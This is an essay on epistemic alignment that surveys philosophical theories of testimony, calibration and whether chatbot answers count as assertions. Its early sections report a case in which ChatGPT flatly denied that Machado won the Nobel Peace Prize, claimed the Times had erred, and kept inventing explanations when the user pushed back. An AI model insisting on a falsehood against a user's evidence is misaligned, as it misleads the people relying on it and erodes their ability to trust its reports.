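# Epistemic alignment: how language models should pass on knowledge to their users

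## Learning from what one is told: the basic ideas

Epistemic alignment is the question of how a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to write replies to what people type, should pass on knowledge to its users. It covers how sure an answer should sound, what evidence should come with it, when the model should decline to answer, and how much of this the user should be able to set. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, use the term for the match between how users want to receive knowledge and how a system delivers it. Philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century about the underlying problem of when one person may believe something just because another person said it. The problem has become practical again because many people now habitually take their questions to a chatbot, as Beisbart (2026) observes in *Epistemology of Artificial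 Intelligence*, and it is not obvious that they are justified in believing the answers.

On 6 January 2026 the philosopher Brian Earp read in a *New York Times* article about Venezuela that the opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the Nobel Peace Prize. He remembered the headlines but knew little about her, so he asked ChatGPT why she had won. ChatGPT replied that she hadn't, and that she had instead won the Sakharov Prize for Freedom of Thought in 2024, together with Edmundo González Urrutia (Earp 2026, *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*). It added that people often loosely call that a "peace prize", and that this had probably prompted his question.

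Earp pasted in the sentence from the *Times*. In its second reply, ChatGPT said that the sentence was factually wrong, that the newspaper had either confused two prizes or misstated the matter outright, and that it should print a correction. Earp was half wondering whether both the *Times* and his own memory were wrong. He searched Google and sent ChatGPT a screenshot of what he found. By his account, ChatGPT kept denying the prize when he pushed back, giving one plausible-sounding explanation after another for why he was wrong.

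Machado had won the Nobel Peace Prize. Salon's *Nobel's cowardly shuffle* (2025) covered both the award, announced on 10 October 2025, and her immediate dedication of it to Donald Trump. Earp points out that the recency of the event is essential to the story. A language model learns from text that its developer collected up to some date, and unless it looks things up, it has no information about later events. Out-of-date answers are an ordinary fault, but ChatGPT also mixed its false claim with true ones and offered a ready explanation of why anyone who thought otherwise was mistaken. The Sakharov Prize exists, Machado did share it, and newspapers do make mistakes.

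### Testimony

ChatGPT appeared to offer Earp what philosophers call testimony, which means telling someone that something is so in order to pass on knowledge. Everyday examples in *What is Transmission?* (Greco, 2015) include a mother telling her three-year-old that there is milk in the refrigerator, a doctor telling a patient that his results came back negative, and a city clerk explaining where to take plastic bottles. In each case, the listener seems to gain the knowledge simply by being told.

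People would know very little without what others have told them. Nobody remembers being born, so people know even their own date of birth only from others. Goldman (1999), in *Social Epistemology*, holds that the utterances and writings of others influence most of what we believe, directly or indirectly. Philosophers agree on little else about testimony, but they mostly agree that it may be the only way to acquire anything like the breadth of knowledge that people credit themselves with, as Gelfert (2018) puts it in *Testimony*. Earp's own evidence against ChatGPT was also testimony, because he had read newspapers rather than watched the Nobel committee at work. He was weighing one source's word against another's, as most people do most of the time.

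Greco also lists cases in which a listener doesn't gain knowledge simply by believing the speaker, even if the speaker is telling the truth. A used-car salesman says that the car has never been in an accident, a suspect tells the police that he wasn't at the scene, and a job applicant assures the interviewer that she has the relevant experience. So some testimony seems to need checking and some doesn't, and the long-running dispute is over which is the normal case.

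### Does a hearer need reasons to trust?

David Hume thought in 1748 that our trust in witnesses rests entirely on our experience that what people report usually turns out to be true. This is reductionism, the view that a hearer needs independent reasons, such as a speaker's track record, to be justified in believing what they hear. It is called reductionism because it reduces testimony to perception, memory and inference. The modern formulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* requires the hearer to have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, reasons that do not ultimately rest on testimony, and to have no undefeated defeater.

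A defeater is a reason that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. For Earp, the sentence in the *Times* was a defeater for ChatGPT's denial. Further reasons can defeat a defeater, which is why the definition includes the word "undefeated". ChatGPT's second reply offered such a reason when it said that the *Times* had mixed up two prizes. If it had, its sentence was no evidence, but the supposed mix-up had no support except ChatGPT's own word.

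Reductionism has a global and a local version. Global reductionists require reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady, the philosopher who named the rival camps in 1973, objected that such reasons are hard to get without relying on more testimony. To check what Alice said, a hearer may have to ask Bill, and to check what Bill said he may have to ask Carly, and the chain either circles back to Alice or never ends. Checking everything in person would avoid this problem, but nobody has time to confirm much of history, medicine and biology. A single grade for all testimony also seems odd, since the same friends can be reliable about their own taste in music and unreliable about politics.

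Local reductionists ask only that the hearer have reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. That standard seems specific enough for Earp's case. He writes that he often turns to ChatGPT for a quick overview of an unfamiliar topic, and a regular user might well build up a decent record of good answers that way. But good answers about settled history don't show that ChatGPT is reliable about the events of the last three months.

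The best-known defence of the local view is Fricker (1994), *Against Gullibility*. She concedes that a global reduction looks hopeless, because children acquire language and most of their picture of the world by trusting people long before they can check anyone's reliability. But a hearer only needs to know that the particular utterance she hears is trustworthy. For Fricker, this requires the speaker to be sincere and competent, meaning that if she sincerely asserted the thing, it would be true. The hearer may assume sincerity by default, provided she stays alert for signs of insincerity. She may assume competence by default only on matters people nearly always get right, such as their own names, what they had for breakfast, or the familiar objects in front of them. On anything else, such as who won an international prize, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and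 circumstances.

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid took the opposite view, and children were his main evidence. He argued in 1764 that trust is strongest in childhood and that experience then restrains it. If trust came from experience, he reasoned, it would grow with experience instead. Reid concluded that nature equips us to believe what others tell us, much as it equips us to believe our eyes. Anti-reductionism, which descends from this idea, holds that a hearer may believe what they are told unless there is a reason for doubt. Coady defended it at book length in 1992. The view fits some everyday cases very naturally. For example, a traveller in a strange country asks a passer-by for directions, and he tells her that the hotel is three blocks down the road. She knows almost nothing about him or about how honest the local people are, yet most of us would say that she is justified in setting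 off.

The usual objection to a presumptive right to trust what one is told is that it permits gullibility. If the absence of doubt is enough to justify belief, a reader may believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website as long as nothing counts against the blogger. Fricker calls this right "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Some philosophers let young children trust by default but require adults to have reasons.

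### Trusting while keeping watch

Much of Fricker's case depends on the idea of monitoring. She says a responsible hearer continually assesses the speaker, mostly unconsciously, so that the hearer would notice and respond to any signs of untrustworthiness. She thinks anti-reductionists cannot ask for this, because the point of a right to trust is to excuse the hearer from such work. On her account, a right to trust that came with a duty to monitor would hardly differ from a duty to assess the speaker.

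Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson replied that anti-reductionists can let a hearer trust by default, with no positive evidence about the speaker, and still require her to be sensitive to defeaters. This sensitivity is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what she would do if a warning sign appeared. Goldberg's example, as Herbert (2025) retells it in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, is Polyanna, who thinks so well of everybody that she would believe any speaker whatever the evidence against them. Suppose she hears a true report from an honest person and has no reason to doubt it. Her belief still looks unjustified, because she would have accepted a lie just as readily. Goldberg and Henderson's anti-reductionist can explain that verdict without accepting Hume's reductionism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* suggests that by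 this stage the two sides may differ mainly over who gets to use the label "anti-reductionism". For practical purposes that seems about right, since both want a hearer who would notice trouble, though they still disagree about whether she also needs evidence in the speaker's favour before she trusts them.

Herbert doubts that monitoring is worth requiring, at least for anyone who values it because it makes beliefs reliable. He argues that social norms push people towards honesty, so most of what people say is true, and a hearer who accepted all of it unmonitored would mostly end up with true beliefs. He also uses studies of lie detection to argue that wherever monitoring works, blind trust would have worked too. The argument has some force for human conversation, but it depends on a high proportion of honest speakers, which is a fact about a population and its norms that we can't simply assume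 holds for a new kind of source.

Earp's case also shows that a reader monitoring an answer may have little evidence to work with. A reader who had missed the news in October and asked the same question would have had no defeater, because she would have remembered no headlines and had no *Times* article open. The reply was fluent and specific, with a date, a co-winner and a diagnosis of the user's supposed confusion. Fricker observes that a speaker's manner often reveals insincerity but not honest error, and that to catch honest error a hearer usually has to know something already about the speaker's strengths and failings. A reader who knew that language models are weak on recent events would have had a reason, even before reading the answer, to check it. Without that knowledge, she could have read the answer closely and still found nothing wrong with it.

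### Error and ignorance

In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), the philosopher Alvin Goldman set questions of justification mostly aside and asked which social practices leave people with more true beliefs. On this approach, a person can fail through error, by believing something false, or through ignorance, by lacking a true belief on the matter. In *Social Epistemology* (2009), Goldman ranks believing the truth as best, having no opinion as worse, and believing the falsehood as worst. The ranking extends to degrees of confidence, so going from 40 to 80 percent sure of a claim is a gain if the claim is true and a loss if it is false.

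Preventing one of the two failures can make the other more likely. Goldman's example is British libel law, which required a newspaper that was sued to prove its allegations true. The European edition of the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Saudi Arabia was monitoring the bank accounts of prominent Saudi businesses to trace money that might be reaching terrorists. One of the businesses sued, and the paper could not prove secret surveillance in open court. Judges had presumably favoured plaintiffs to keep false and defamatory stories from readers, but this also led papers that feared a lawsuit to withhold true stories. In 2006 Britain's highest court accepted the paper's argument that the article was in the public interest, and Goldman thinks the change will probably leave the public better informed on balance.

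A language model's developer faces the same problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The developer now has it decline whenever it is unsure, which researchers call abstention. If the model were unsure about exactly the 20 questions it got wrong, abstention would remove every wrong answer and no right ones. In practice, its unsureness will be a rough guide. Say it declines 30 questions, 15 that it would have got wrong and 15 that it would have got right. A user who believes every answer now comes away with 5 false beliefs instead of 20, and 65 true ones instead of 80. Clark and colleagues compare error and ignorance to the false alarms and misses of statistical testing. In both settings, a stricter threshold applied to evidence of the same quality reduces error but increases ignorance, and only better evidence reduces both.

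Goldman's ranking doesn't determine how many truths are worth giving up to avoid an error. Giving up fifteen truths to avoid fifteen errors is worthwhile if a false belief does more harm than a true one does good, which is likely for drug doses and unlikely for a pub quiz. Hearers face this choice as well as developers. Someone who believes only sources with a track record will miss many truths, while someone who trusts by default will pick up more truths and more falsehoods. The dispute between Hume's followers and Reid's is therefore partly about whether it is worse to miss truths or to believe falsehoods.

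### Calibration, in the model and in the user

A model can soften the trade-off by indicating how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Of all the answers that a well-calibrated model presents as 80 percent sure, about 80 percent are correct. Calibration describes many answers taken together, so a single error doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated. ChatGPT's flat denial to Earp was wrong, but a model that sounds certain a thousand times and errs in ten of them is still fairly well calibrated. The denial would indicate poor calibration if equally confident replies about similarly recent events were often wrong.

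Calibrated reliance is a property of the user, who accepts a source's answers when they are right and rejects them when they are wrong. A model may hedge in all the right places while its user skips over the hedges, and an experienced user may have learned which subjects to double-check even though the model sounds equally sure of everything. Earp rejected a wrong answer, but calibrated reliance also requires accepting right ones. A person who disbelieved everything ChatGPT produced would have done just as well on the Machado question and much worse on the rest.

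Goldman gives a reason to think that hearers do better when their reliance on a speaker is calibrated. Suppose a hearer is 50 percent confident in a claim, and the speaker would assert it 90 times in 100 if it were true and 30 times in 100 if it were false. If the hearer knows these rates and updates by the rules of probability, the assertion raises her confidence to 75 percent. If she wrongly thinks the speaker would assert a falsehood only 5 times in 100, it raises her confidence to about 95 percent, which is much higher than is justified. Goldman and Moshe Shaked proved that when a hearer's estimates of the two rates match the real ones, her confidence can be expected to move towards the truth, so long as she did not begin completely certain and the two rates differ. Goldman admits that it isn't easy to get the estimates to match. It is a good deal harder with a chatbot, whose reliability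 varies by topic while it sounds much the same on all of them, than with a friend one has known for years.

### What is in dispute

A language model's developers decide, deliberately or not, how readily it answers, how it expresses uncertainty and what support it gives for its answers, and these choices shape what many people believe. Epistemic alignment is the problem of making these choices well. People who disagree about how to do so often disagree about more basic questions, starting with what kind of source a model is. Clark and colleagues suppose that users will mostly accept an answer without citations if they know of no defeater (a reason to doubt it). They identify this with anti-reductionism, which treats the model as a speaker. But Fricker's account of trustworthiness starts from sincerity, and it is hard to say what it would mean for ChatGPT to have been sincere with Earp. If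 a model is more like a thermometer than a witness, users may need some other justification for believing its answers.

Users also have to decide how far to defer to a model. Earp was right not to defer, but a user who overrules a model every time it contradicts his memory will sometimes reject the more reliable source, and will do so more often as models improve. The right balance between the risk of believing something false and the risk of missing something true also depends on the user. The pub-quiz player and the nurse with a question about a dose want different balances, and it is an open question whether users should choose their own or every answer should meet one standard.

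## The view that a model's answer is not testimony

Several philosophers would say that ChatGPT never told Earp anything. It produced sentences in the form of a denial, but in their view telling requires someone to do it, and nobody did. If they are right, the anti-reductionist's presumption in favour of believing what one is told doesn't apply to Earp's exchange, and he needs some other reason to believe what he read.

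How much this matters depends on one's theory of testimony. Reductionists already ask hearers for independent evidence that a speaker is reliable, so they can ask the same of a chatbot's users and give up very little. The loss is greatest on the assurance view. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) defines this as the view that a hearer may believe what a speaker says because the speaker has guaranteed that it is true, and that this guarantee is not itself evidence. If nobody gives that guarantee for a chatbot's answer, the user lacks this kind of justification for believing it.

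### Answering for a claim

Most writers on AI ethics agree that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does. They call it a "responsibility gap" when a machine causes harm that no person could have foreseen or controlled. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that anyone who accepts this must accept a second gap, between a machine's output and what gives people a reason to believe.

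This view relies on Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who treats assertion as an action that the speaker has to answer for. Someone who asserts that an object is made wholly of copper commits herself to the object conducting electricity and not being aluminium. She must defend the claim if anyone challenges it, and she must act in keeping with it. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but who isn't prepared to grab a favourite toy and run. The child doesn't grasp what his words commit him to, so he hasn't really made the claim.

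Sparrow and Flenady's argument can be set out like this:

1. To assert something is to commit oneself to it and to become answerable to others for it.
2. Only a moral agent, something that others can hold responsible for its actions, can be answerable in this way.
3. Machines are not moral agents.
4. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
5. An output that nobody has asserted gives no reason for belief until a person takes responsibility for it.

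They defend the third premise by appealing to remorse and punishment. They say that we can hold something responsible only if we can make sense of its feeling remorse, and that we tell remorse from irritation by people's faces and voices. It is hard to know what would count as remorse in something that looks like a filing cabinet. They admit that this defence is controversial, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A reader who has another reason to think that machines aren't moral agents can use that reason instead.

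The fifth step is the one that matters to users, and it is weaker than it looks. Brandom gives another example, a parrot trained to reliably squawk "That is red!" at red things. He says the parrot works at most as a measuring instrument, since it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green. But he accepts that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together. So the squawk gives anyone who knows about the correlation a reason to believe that something red is there.

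Sparrow and Flenady compare the outputs of AI to these squawks, so they accept that a person may watch a machine over time, conclude that it tracks something, and form beliefs on that basis, though she is responsible for doing so. They say that observed reliability may be enough without an explanation of how the machine works, provided the observer's peers regard her as a sound judge. On their view, then, people can learn from a model, but "the AI said so" is an incomplete justification, and some person has to supply the rest.

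Reliability is harder to establish for a chatbot than for a parrot. The parrot has one squawk for one condition, so an afternoon of testing with coloured cards would show whether the squawk is reliable. ChatGPT produces sentences on nearly every subject, so a user who believes it only because its answers correlate with the truth needs that correlation to hold for the kind of question she is asking.

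### Imitating an act of telling

Elizabeth Fricker argued in a 1994 paper that hearers need reasons for trust. In *Real and Fake Testimony*, a talk at Oxford, Fricker (2023) argued that the output of an AI system is "fake testimony". Her central case of testimony is one person telling another something face to face. Letters, broadcasts, newspapers and anonymous web pages depart from this case by degrees, but they all still have a human source. Her first premise is that testimony is an intentional act of communication. Her second is that the output of Siri, a phone's navigation voice or ChatGPT only mimics such an act, and achieves its makers' intended effect through that mimicry. It follows that the output is not testimony.

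People wrote the text ChatGPT learned from, but that doesn't make its answers their testimony. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits the products of people's telling each other things, but not their standing as tellers. It predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice better than the details a hearer would use to check a claim, such as who said what, where they got it, and what reasons there were to doubt it. A newspaper reader can ask which reporter wrote a story and whether the newspaper has corrected it. Earp couldn't trace ChatGPT's denial to anyone, and it may not have come from any particular person.

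Calling testimony "fake" doesn't settle whether it is a worse source of knowledge. Fricker herself asks whether a difference in kind between fake and real testimony entails a difference in how they can spread information. Fakes vary in how well they serve the purpose of the real thing. A forged banknote is worthless once a shopkeeper spots it, because a banknote's value depends on who issued it, but artificial light is still good to read by.

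A model's answer does differ from testimony in one respect. Fricker's earlier account rested trust on a speaker's sincerity and competence. If no one is telling us anything, there is no sincerity to presume, so trust has to rest on competence alone. Álvarez and Espinosa make a similar point with an argument from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A person can say what he disbelieves without anything being wrong with him, but a machine whose output departs from its normal inner state has broken down. They conclude that we can rely on machines but can't trust them. A driver has no reason to feel let down by a speedometer that fails, but a patient may reasonably blame a doctor who misses a common disease.

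People can still learn from a model's answers. Álvarez and Espinosa mention a boy in chronic pain who saw 17 doctors but received an accurate diagnosis only after his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT. One success doesn't show that the method is reliable, or that the mother knew the answer as soon as she read it. But the output led her to a truth that the genuine testimony of 17 doctors had not, which would be odd if fake testimony had no evidential value.

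When a text has no author, readers lose another kind of evidence. The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues that when people share words they care mainly about the thinking that produced them, and that no such thinking produces a model's text. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a more modest claim in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026). If an expert wrote a paper, that is some evidence that its thesis deserves thought, and better evidence than if a model had generated the same words. This seems right for philosophy, where readers have to decide which of many clever arguments are worth their time. It matters less for a question like who won a prize, where readers mostly want to know whether the answer is true.

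### Giving one's word

Mahrad Almotahari, a philosopher at Edinburgh, sets aside the usual complaint that models lack beliefs and intentions. He thinks it is too easy to answer. Someone could grant the complaint, call the model's outputs "quasi-assertions", and say that they carry information to the hearer in just the way assertions do. A good objection has to show that the knowledge travels differently. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, looks for the difference in cooperation:

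1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect" for the hearer.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To make an assertion, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that the best examples of assertion do.
5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models cannot make assertions.

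Respect here is a disposition to give something its proper weight in deciding what to do, and then to act accordingly. It needn't be moral, as when a boxer respects his opponent's left hook. Discursive respect is the same disposition towards what one's partner wants from the conversation, which is often a true answer to a question. The idea of cooperation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who thought that people in a conversation share a principle of saying what its purpose requires. Almotahari imagines asking a lost-looking stranger at a station whether he needs help. When the stranger says yes and starts to explain, Almotahari says that he was only curious and wishes him luck. That would be rude, and it would also show that he didn't understand what his question had committed him to.

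The argument for the second premise is indirect. In a project that depends on cooperation, anyone who receives respect owes it in return, because otherwise he is freeloading. So if ChatGPT had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it the same. But a user who closes the tab halfway through a reply doesn't owe ChatGPT an apology or an explanation, so it has no discursive respect for him. Almotahari suggests that the model lacks the necessary vulnerability, since being brushed off can make a person feel small but can't harm a model in that way.

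This argument is ingenious, but it relies heavily on the duty to reciprocate. The definition of respect mentions only a disposition to weigh the other's goal properly and act on it. A system could be very good at giving relevant, informative and true answers without being able to suffer from rudeness. Almotahari would reply that such a system still lacks anything with the significance of discursive respect, because it imposes no duty on us. That may be right, but it isn't clear why the hearer's knowledge should depend on that duty. When a stranger gives a traveller good directions, she finds her hotel because he was disposed to get things right for her, and his capacity for hurt feelings seems to play no part.

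Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller raise the same doubt when they ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Almotahari answers that the employee cooperates with the passengers and the computer doesn't. He has to make an exception for an employee who reads out announcements mindlessly. This is a significant concession, because the passengers learn about a gate change either way.

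He acknowledges that the argument takes little away from users. A speech act can still pass on knowledge if it is reliable enough, he says, and models might do this roughly as macaque calls or clocks do. He borrows the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between a person telling me something and my being able to tell something by observing him. If models belong with the second, people can learn from them but cannot take their word for anything, because models do not give their word. Greater accuracy would make a model more reliable, as it would a clock, but would not affect the second premise.

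### Indifference to the truth

The fourth and best-known argument is that language models produce "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's word for statements made without concern for whether they are true. Liars do care about the truth, because they want to steer people away from it. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* gives the example of politicians who may not know what is true and only want to seem knowledgeable. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply the word to everything language models produce, including true answers, and object to calling the falsehoods "hallucinations".

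The charge is that statements produced without concern for truth are bullshit, and that language models produce all their statements this way, so all their statements are bullshit. To draw advice for users from this conclusion, one must add the premise that nobody should believe bullshit just because it was said.

Critics have mostly attacked the second step, or the fit between the two. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* objects that Frankfurt's definition was about people who have beliefs. Almotahari thinks the label may even give the models too much credit. A human bullshitter knows that truth ought to govern what one says and disregards it, which makes him blameworthy, and Almotahari doubts that a model understands this much. *ChatGPT is Still Bullshit*, by the same three authors as the original paper, replies to the critics; its abstract appears in PhAI's *Book of Abstracts* (2025).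 It lists complaints that the term may treat models as if they were people, may depart from Frankfurt, may mislead readers about how useful the technology is, and may be less apt than other terms. It accepts that these deserve a response but denies that any is decisive.

They may well be right about the word, but "without concern for truth" can mean two things. It can mean that the source has no attitude towards the truth, which is also true of a thermometer, or that its output doesn't vary with the truth. Only the second meaning gives a user grounds for disbelief. Goldman's rule for updating on a speaker's word shows why, because it compares how often the speaker would assert a claim if it were true and if it were false. If a speaker would assert it 60 times in 100 either way, a hearer who starts at 50 percent stays there, because the assertion provides no information. If a model's answers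 were like that on every subject, nobody could learn anything from them. But where the two rates differ, the answers are evidence whether or not the model cares about anything.

Whether they differ depends on the subject and on how developers train and equip the model. Developers first train a model to continue text plausibly, which rewards true sentences only to the extent that they are also likely. They then train it further, sometimes for accuracy or for staying close to sources. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, in *AI assertion*, hold that assertion requires outputs whose function is to describe how things are. They say that models with only the first kind of training fail this requirement, and they consider models further trained for "groundedness" separately. That seems the right place to draw a line, since it concerns the purpose of the training and not what the model feels. Wyatt,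 in *Output first*, goes further and proposes to judge whether a model bullshits by the quality of its outputs alone. His proposal would let researchers test the charge, but it would abandon Frankfurt's idea.

### Could a company stand behind the answers?

All four arguments leave room for learning from a model as one learns from an instrument. They also leave room for testimony, if a person or an organisation is willing to be the speaker. Sparrow and Flenady think this happens constantly. People suppose they are relying on a machine when they are relying on a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator who has vouched for it. Whoever vouches for the machine usually needs some way of telling whether it works. They also need standing among people who can judge them, such as membership of a profession or a history of sound judgement. The community can later withdraw its permission, much as judges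 revise an earlier ruling, so Sparrow and Flenady say the gap can be "plastered over" but never closed.

A company might vouch for a model in general by saying, for example, that it answers 90% of questions about drug interactions correctly. This is ordinary testimony from the company, which a user can assess like any other claim a seller makes about its product. It gives her the same kind of reason to trust the model that she would have for trusting a thermometer. But the company hasn't asserted any particular answer the model gives, such as that two given drugs are safe together.

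Taking responsibility for each answer is more demanding. A newspaper can do it because an editor reads the story first, whereas nobody at OpenAI had read the reply to Earp. Sparrow and Flenady worry that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for claims they neither made nor could check, but this worry seems overstated for companies. A bottling firm is responsible for every bottle though no employee has tasted them all, and it can set its prices and quality checks accordingly. Customers can also sanction a firm more easily than a model, which helps meet Butlin and Viebahn's second requirement for assertion, that those who deal with the speaker can sanction it.

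However, compensation isn't quite what a speaker owes. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that assertions always create commitments, and that chatbots leave a gap between persons because these commitments are made to someone. If a friend had told Earp that Machado hadn't won, he could have asked the friend how she knew, and she would have owed him her reasons or a retraction. ChatGPT gave reasons when he pushed back, but no one was committed to them. To fill the friend's role, a company would need someone whom users could challenge and who could withdraw the answer. That is realistic for a hospital's drug-information service backed by pharmacists, but much less so for a general chatbot that answers anyone about anything, whatever the law may require of its maker.

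A user who pastes a model's paragraph into an email and signs it has asserted it herself, and saying where she got it doesn't excuse her if it turns out to be false. Sparrow and Flenady borrow the philosopher John McDowell's distinction between excuse and justification. She may offer "the machine said so" as an excuse, but it doesn't justify the claim. To justify it, she would have to give reasons for thinking the machine reliable.

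### What the view asks of designers

If an answer becomes testimony only when someone takes responsibility for it, a user needs to know who has done so and for what. A service could name who is responsible for a given kind of claim, state the limits of that responsibility, and provide a way to dispute an answer. A general notice that the system may make mistakes is honest, but it signals that the company isn't vouching for the answer and leaves the user to vouch for it herself.

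The view also counts against wording that imitates personal assurance. "Trust me" and "I promise" offer a guarantee when there is no one to stand behind it. Apologies have a similar problem, since an apology is normally a way of owning up to something. Philosophers have begun to examine chatbots' apologies, for example in *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025). ChatGPT's advice that the *Times* should print a correction is another example of imitated assurance. A listener could reasonably take that advice from a person as a sign that he had checked, since he would be risking some embarrassment, but ChatGPT risked nothing by giving it.

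Designers should remove phrases that raise a user's confidence without giving her any evidence. Banning every sentence that sounds like a person talking would be too strict, since a navigation voice that says "turn left" mimics an instruction and does drivers no harm. On this view, "I'm sure" is acceptable only if it reflects how often such answers are right, and in that case the designer could state the frequency instead. A user who has no speaker to trust needs facts about the instrument, especially about where it fails. For Earp's question, the useful fact was the date when the model's information ended.

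## The view that a reliable answer can give knowledge without a human speaker

In a case invented by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, Stella is a devoutly Christian schoolteacher who rejects the theory of evolution. But she thinks she has a duty to teach what the scientific evidence supports, so she gives her class an accurate lesson on evolution, and the pupils believe her. Lackey holds that the pupils now know something Stella doesn't, since Stella doesn't believe what she taught and knowledge requires belief.

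Most of the philosophers who deny that ChatGPT told Earp anything still accept that people can learn from a model, roughly as they learn from a clock. This is the main point for reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. If they are right, a reader can gain knowledge from a model's answer even though nobody believes it or vouches for it, as long as answers of that kind are usually correct.

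### Learning from words

Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, a review of Lackey's 2008 book of that name, contrasts Lackey's view of testimony with the usual one. Lackey thinks that a hearer learns from a speaker's statement itself, by understanding and accepting it. On the usual view, the hearer learns from the speaker's beliefs, and the statement is only a means of expressing them. Because people mostly say what they believe, the two views have the same implications for most conversations, but they differ in the case of Stella, whose statements about evolution are reliable although her beliefs about it are false.

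In one of Lackey's stranger cases, brain damage makes a woman mistake deer for horses, but she lies about animals so consistently that whenever she sees a deer, she says it is a deer. In another, a surgeon wrongly tells a patient that an operation has made her eyesight unreliable. She sees a badger, can't help believing her eyes, and tells a friend about it without mentioning the surgeon's warning. The warning is a defeater for her belief, so she doesn't know there is a badger. Her friend hasn't heard the warning and has a true report from someone whose eyes work well, so Lackey says he does know.

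These cases are meant as counterexamples to the transmission principle. Baggio's *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems* states the principle as follows: if a hearer knows something and believes it solely because a speaker told her, then the speaker must know it too. The word "solely" excludes hearers who have other evidence. The principle is appealing because testimony seems to pass knowledge from one person to another, and a speaker can't pass on knowledge she doesn't have.

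Baggio calls such principles "counter-closure" principles because they go from what someone knows back to its source. The version for inference also faces a counterexample. A man with a meeting at 7 p.m. reads 2:58 on his watch and concludes that he isn't late. He surely knows this, although the time is 2:57 and he reasoned from a false premise.

Defenders of transmission can retreat to a weaker principle, which requires only that the first person in the chain know. Stella's case is consistent with this principle, because she learned her lesson from books, and the biologists behind those books knew that evolution happened. The badger case conflicts with it, because the patient is the first person in the chain and she doesn't know. But the badger case is less convincing, since someone who learned about the surgeon's warning might well say that the friend had been lucky.

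### From Stella to a diagnostic program

Baggio argues that a machine can take Stella's place. He imagines HealthBot-X, a medical program with no beliefs. Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for over five years, and no expert can explain them. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and history, and the program suggests he might have stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors form their beliefs about his condition from the program's output alone and later confirm the diagnosis. Baggio thinks this has the same structure as Stella's lesson. In both cases, the hearers accept an accurate message from a source they think dependable, and the source doesn't believe the message, so if the pupils gain knowledge, the doctors should too.

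One objection is that Stella and HealthBot-X only relay knowledge whose real source is the textbook or the antibody test. Baggio replies, following Lackey, that pupils could still learn from the textbook if its author were also a creationist. Similarly, doctors could rely on an accurate report by a laboratory technician who deeply distrusted conventional medicine.

This reply is more convincing for the teacher than for the program. HealthBot-X suggests that Tom *might* have the syndrome. That is a good reason to order the test, but most doctors would probably say they knew the diagnosis only once they had the result. Baggio answers that the doctors gained a basic grasp of the case from the program and a better one from the test, but a hypothesis worth testing is not yet knowledge. The example would be stronger if the program had stated the diagnosis outright and had a long record of getting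 such cases right.

His other example is a real program, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicted the structures of proteins that biologists had been unable to work out. No person knew those structures first, so even the weaker transmission principle fails if AlphaFold's predictions are testimony. The predictions probably aren't testimony, since a predicted shape is more like an instrument reading than a statement.

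There is a simpler way to reach Baggio's conclusion. If a model's answer is testimony, Stella's case suggests that the model needn't know what it passes on. If the answer isn't testimony, the transmission principle doesn't apply, and the model needn't know the answer any more than a thermometer needs to know the temperature. Either way, the model's lack of knowledge doesn't prevent its users from gaining knowledge, but its answers must be reliable. Stella's lesson was reliable because she followed good books carefully. Showing that ChatGPT is comparably reliable takes much more work.

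### Reading a model as an instrument

The philosopher Billy Wheeler argued in 2020 that some machines testify. According to the summary in *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024), Wheeler counts anything that can deceive or withhold information depending on the situation as a testifier. He thinks some machines can do this, so a reliabilist theory of testimony covers them, and a person who believes such a machine is justified only if it is reliable. Iizuka doubts that chatbots like ChatGPT have this ability. Even if Iizuka is right, Wheeler's requirement of reliability still makes sense, because an ability to deceive would hardly make a robot's word more worth believing.

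Sanford Goldberg distinguishes instrument-based beliefs, which a person forms by reading a device, from beliefs formed by taking a speaker's word. He thinks that a speaker, unlike a device, can be assessed as a rational and responsible agent. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, quotes his remark that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, "but not the computer itself".

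Ernest Sosa, another American philosopher, proposed two conditions for a justified belief of this kind. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is. A tourist who reads 26 degrees off a hotel thermometer has such a basis if he has used thermometers successfully before, or if other people have told him that they work. He can have this basis without knowing whether this particular thermometer is reliable.

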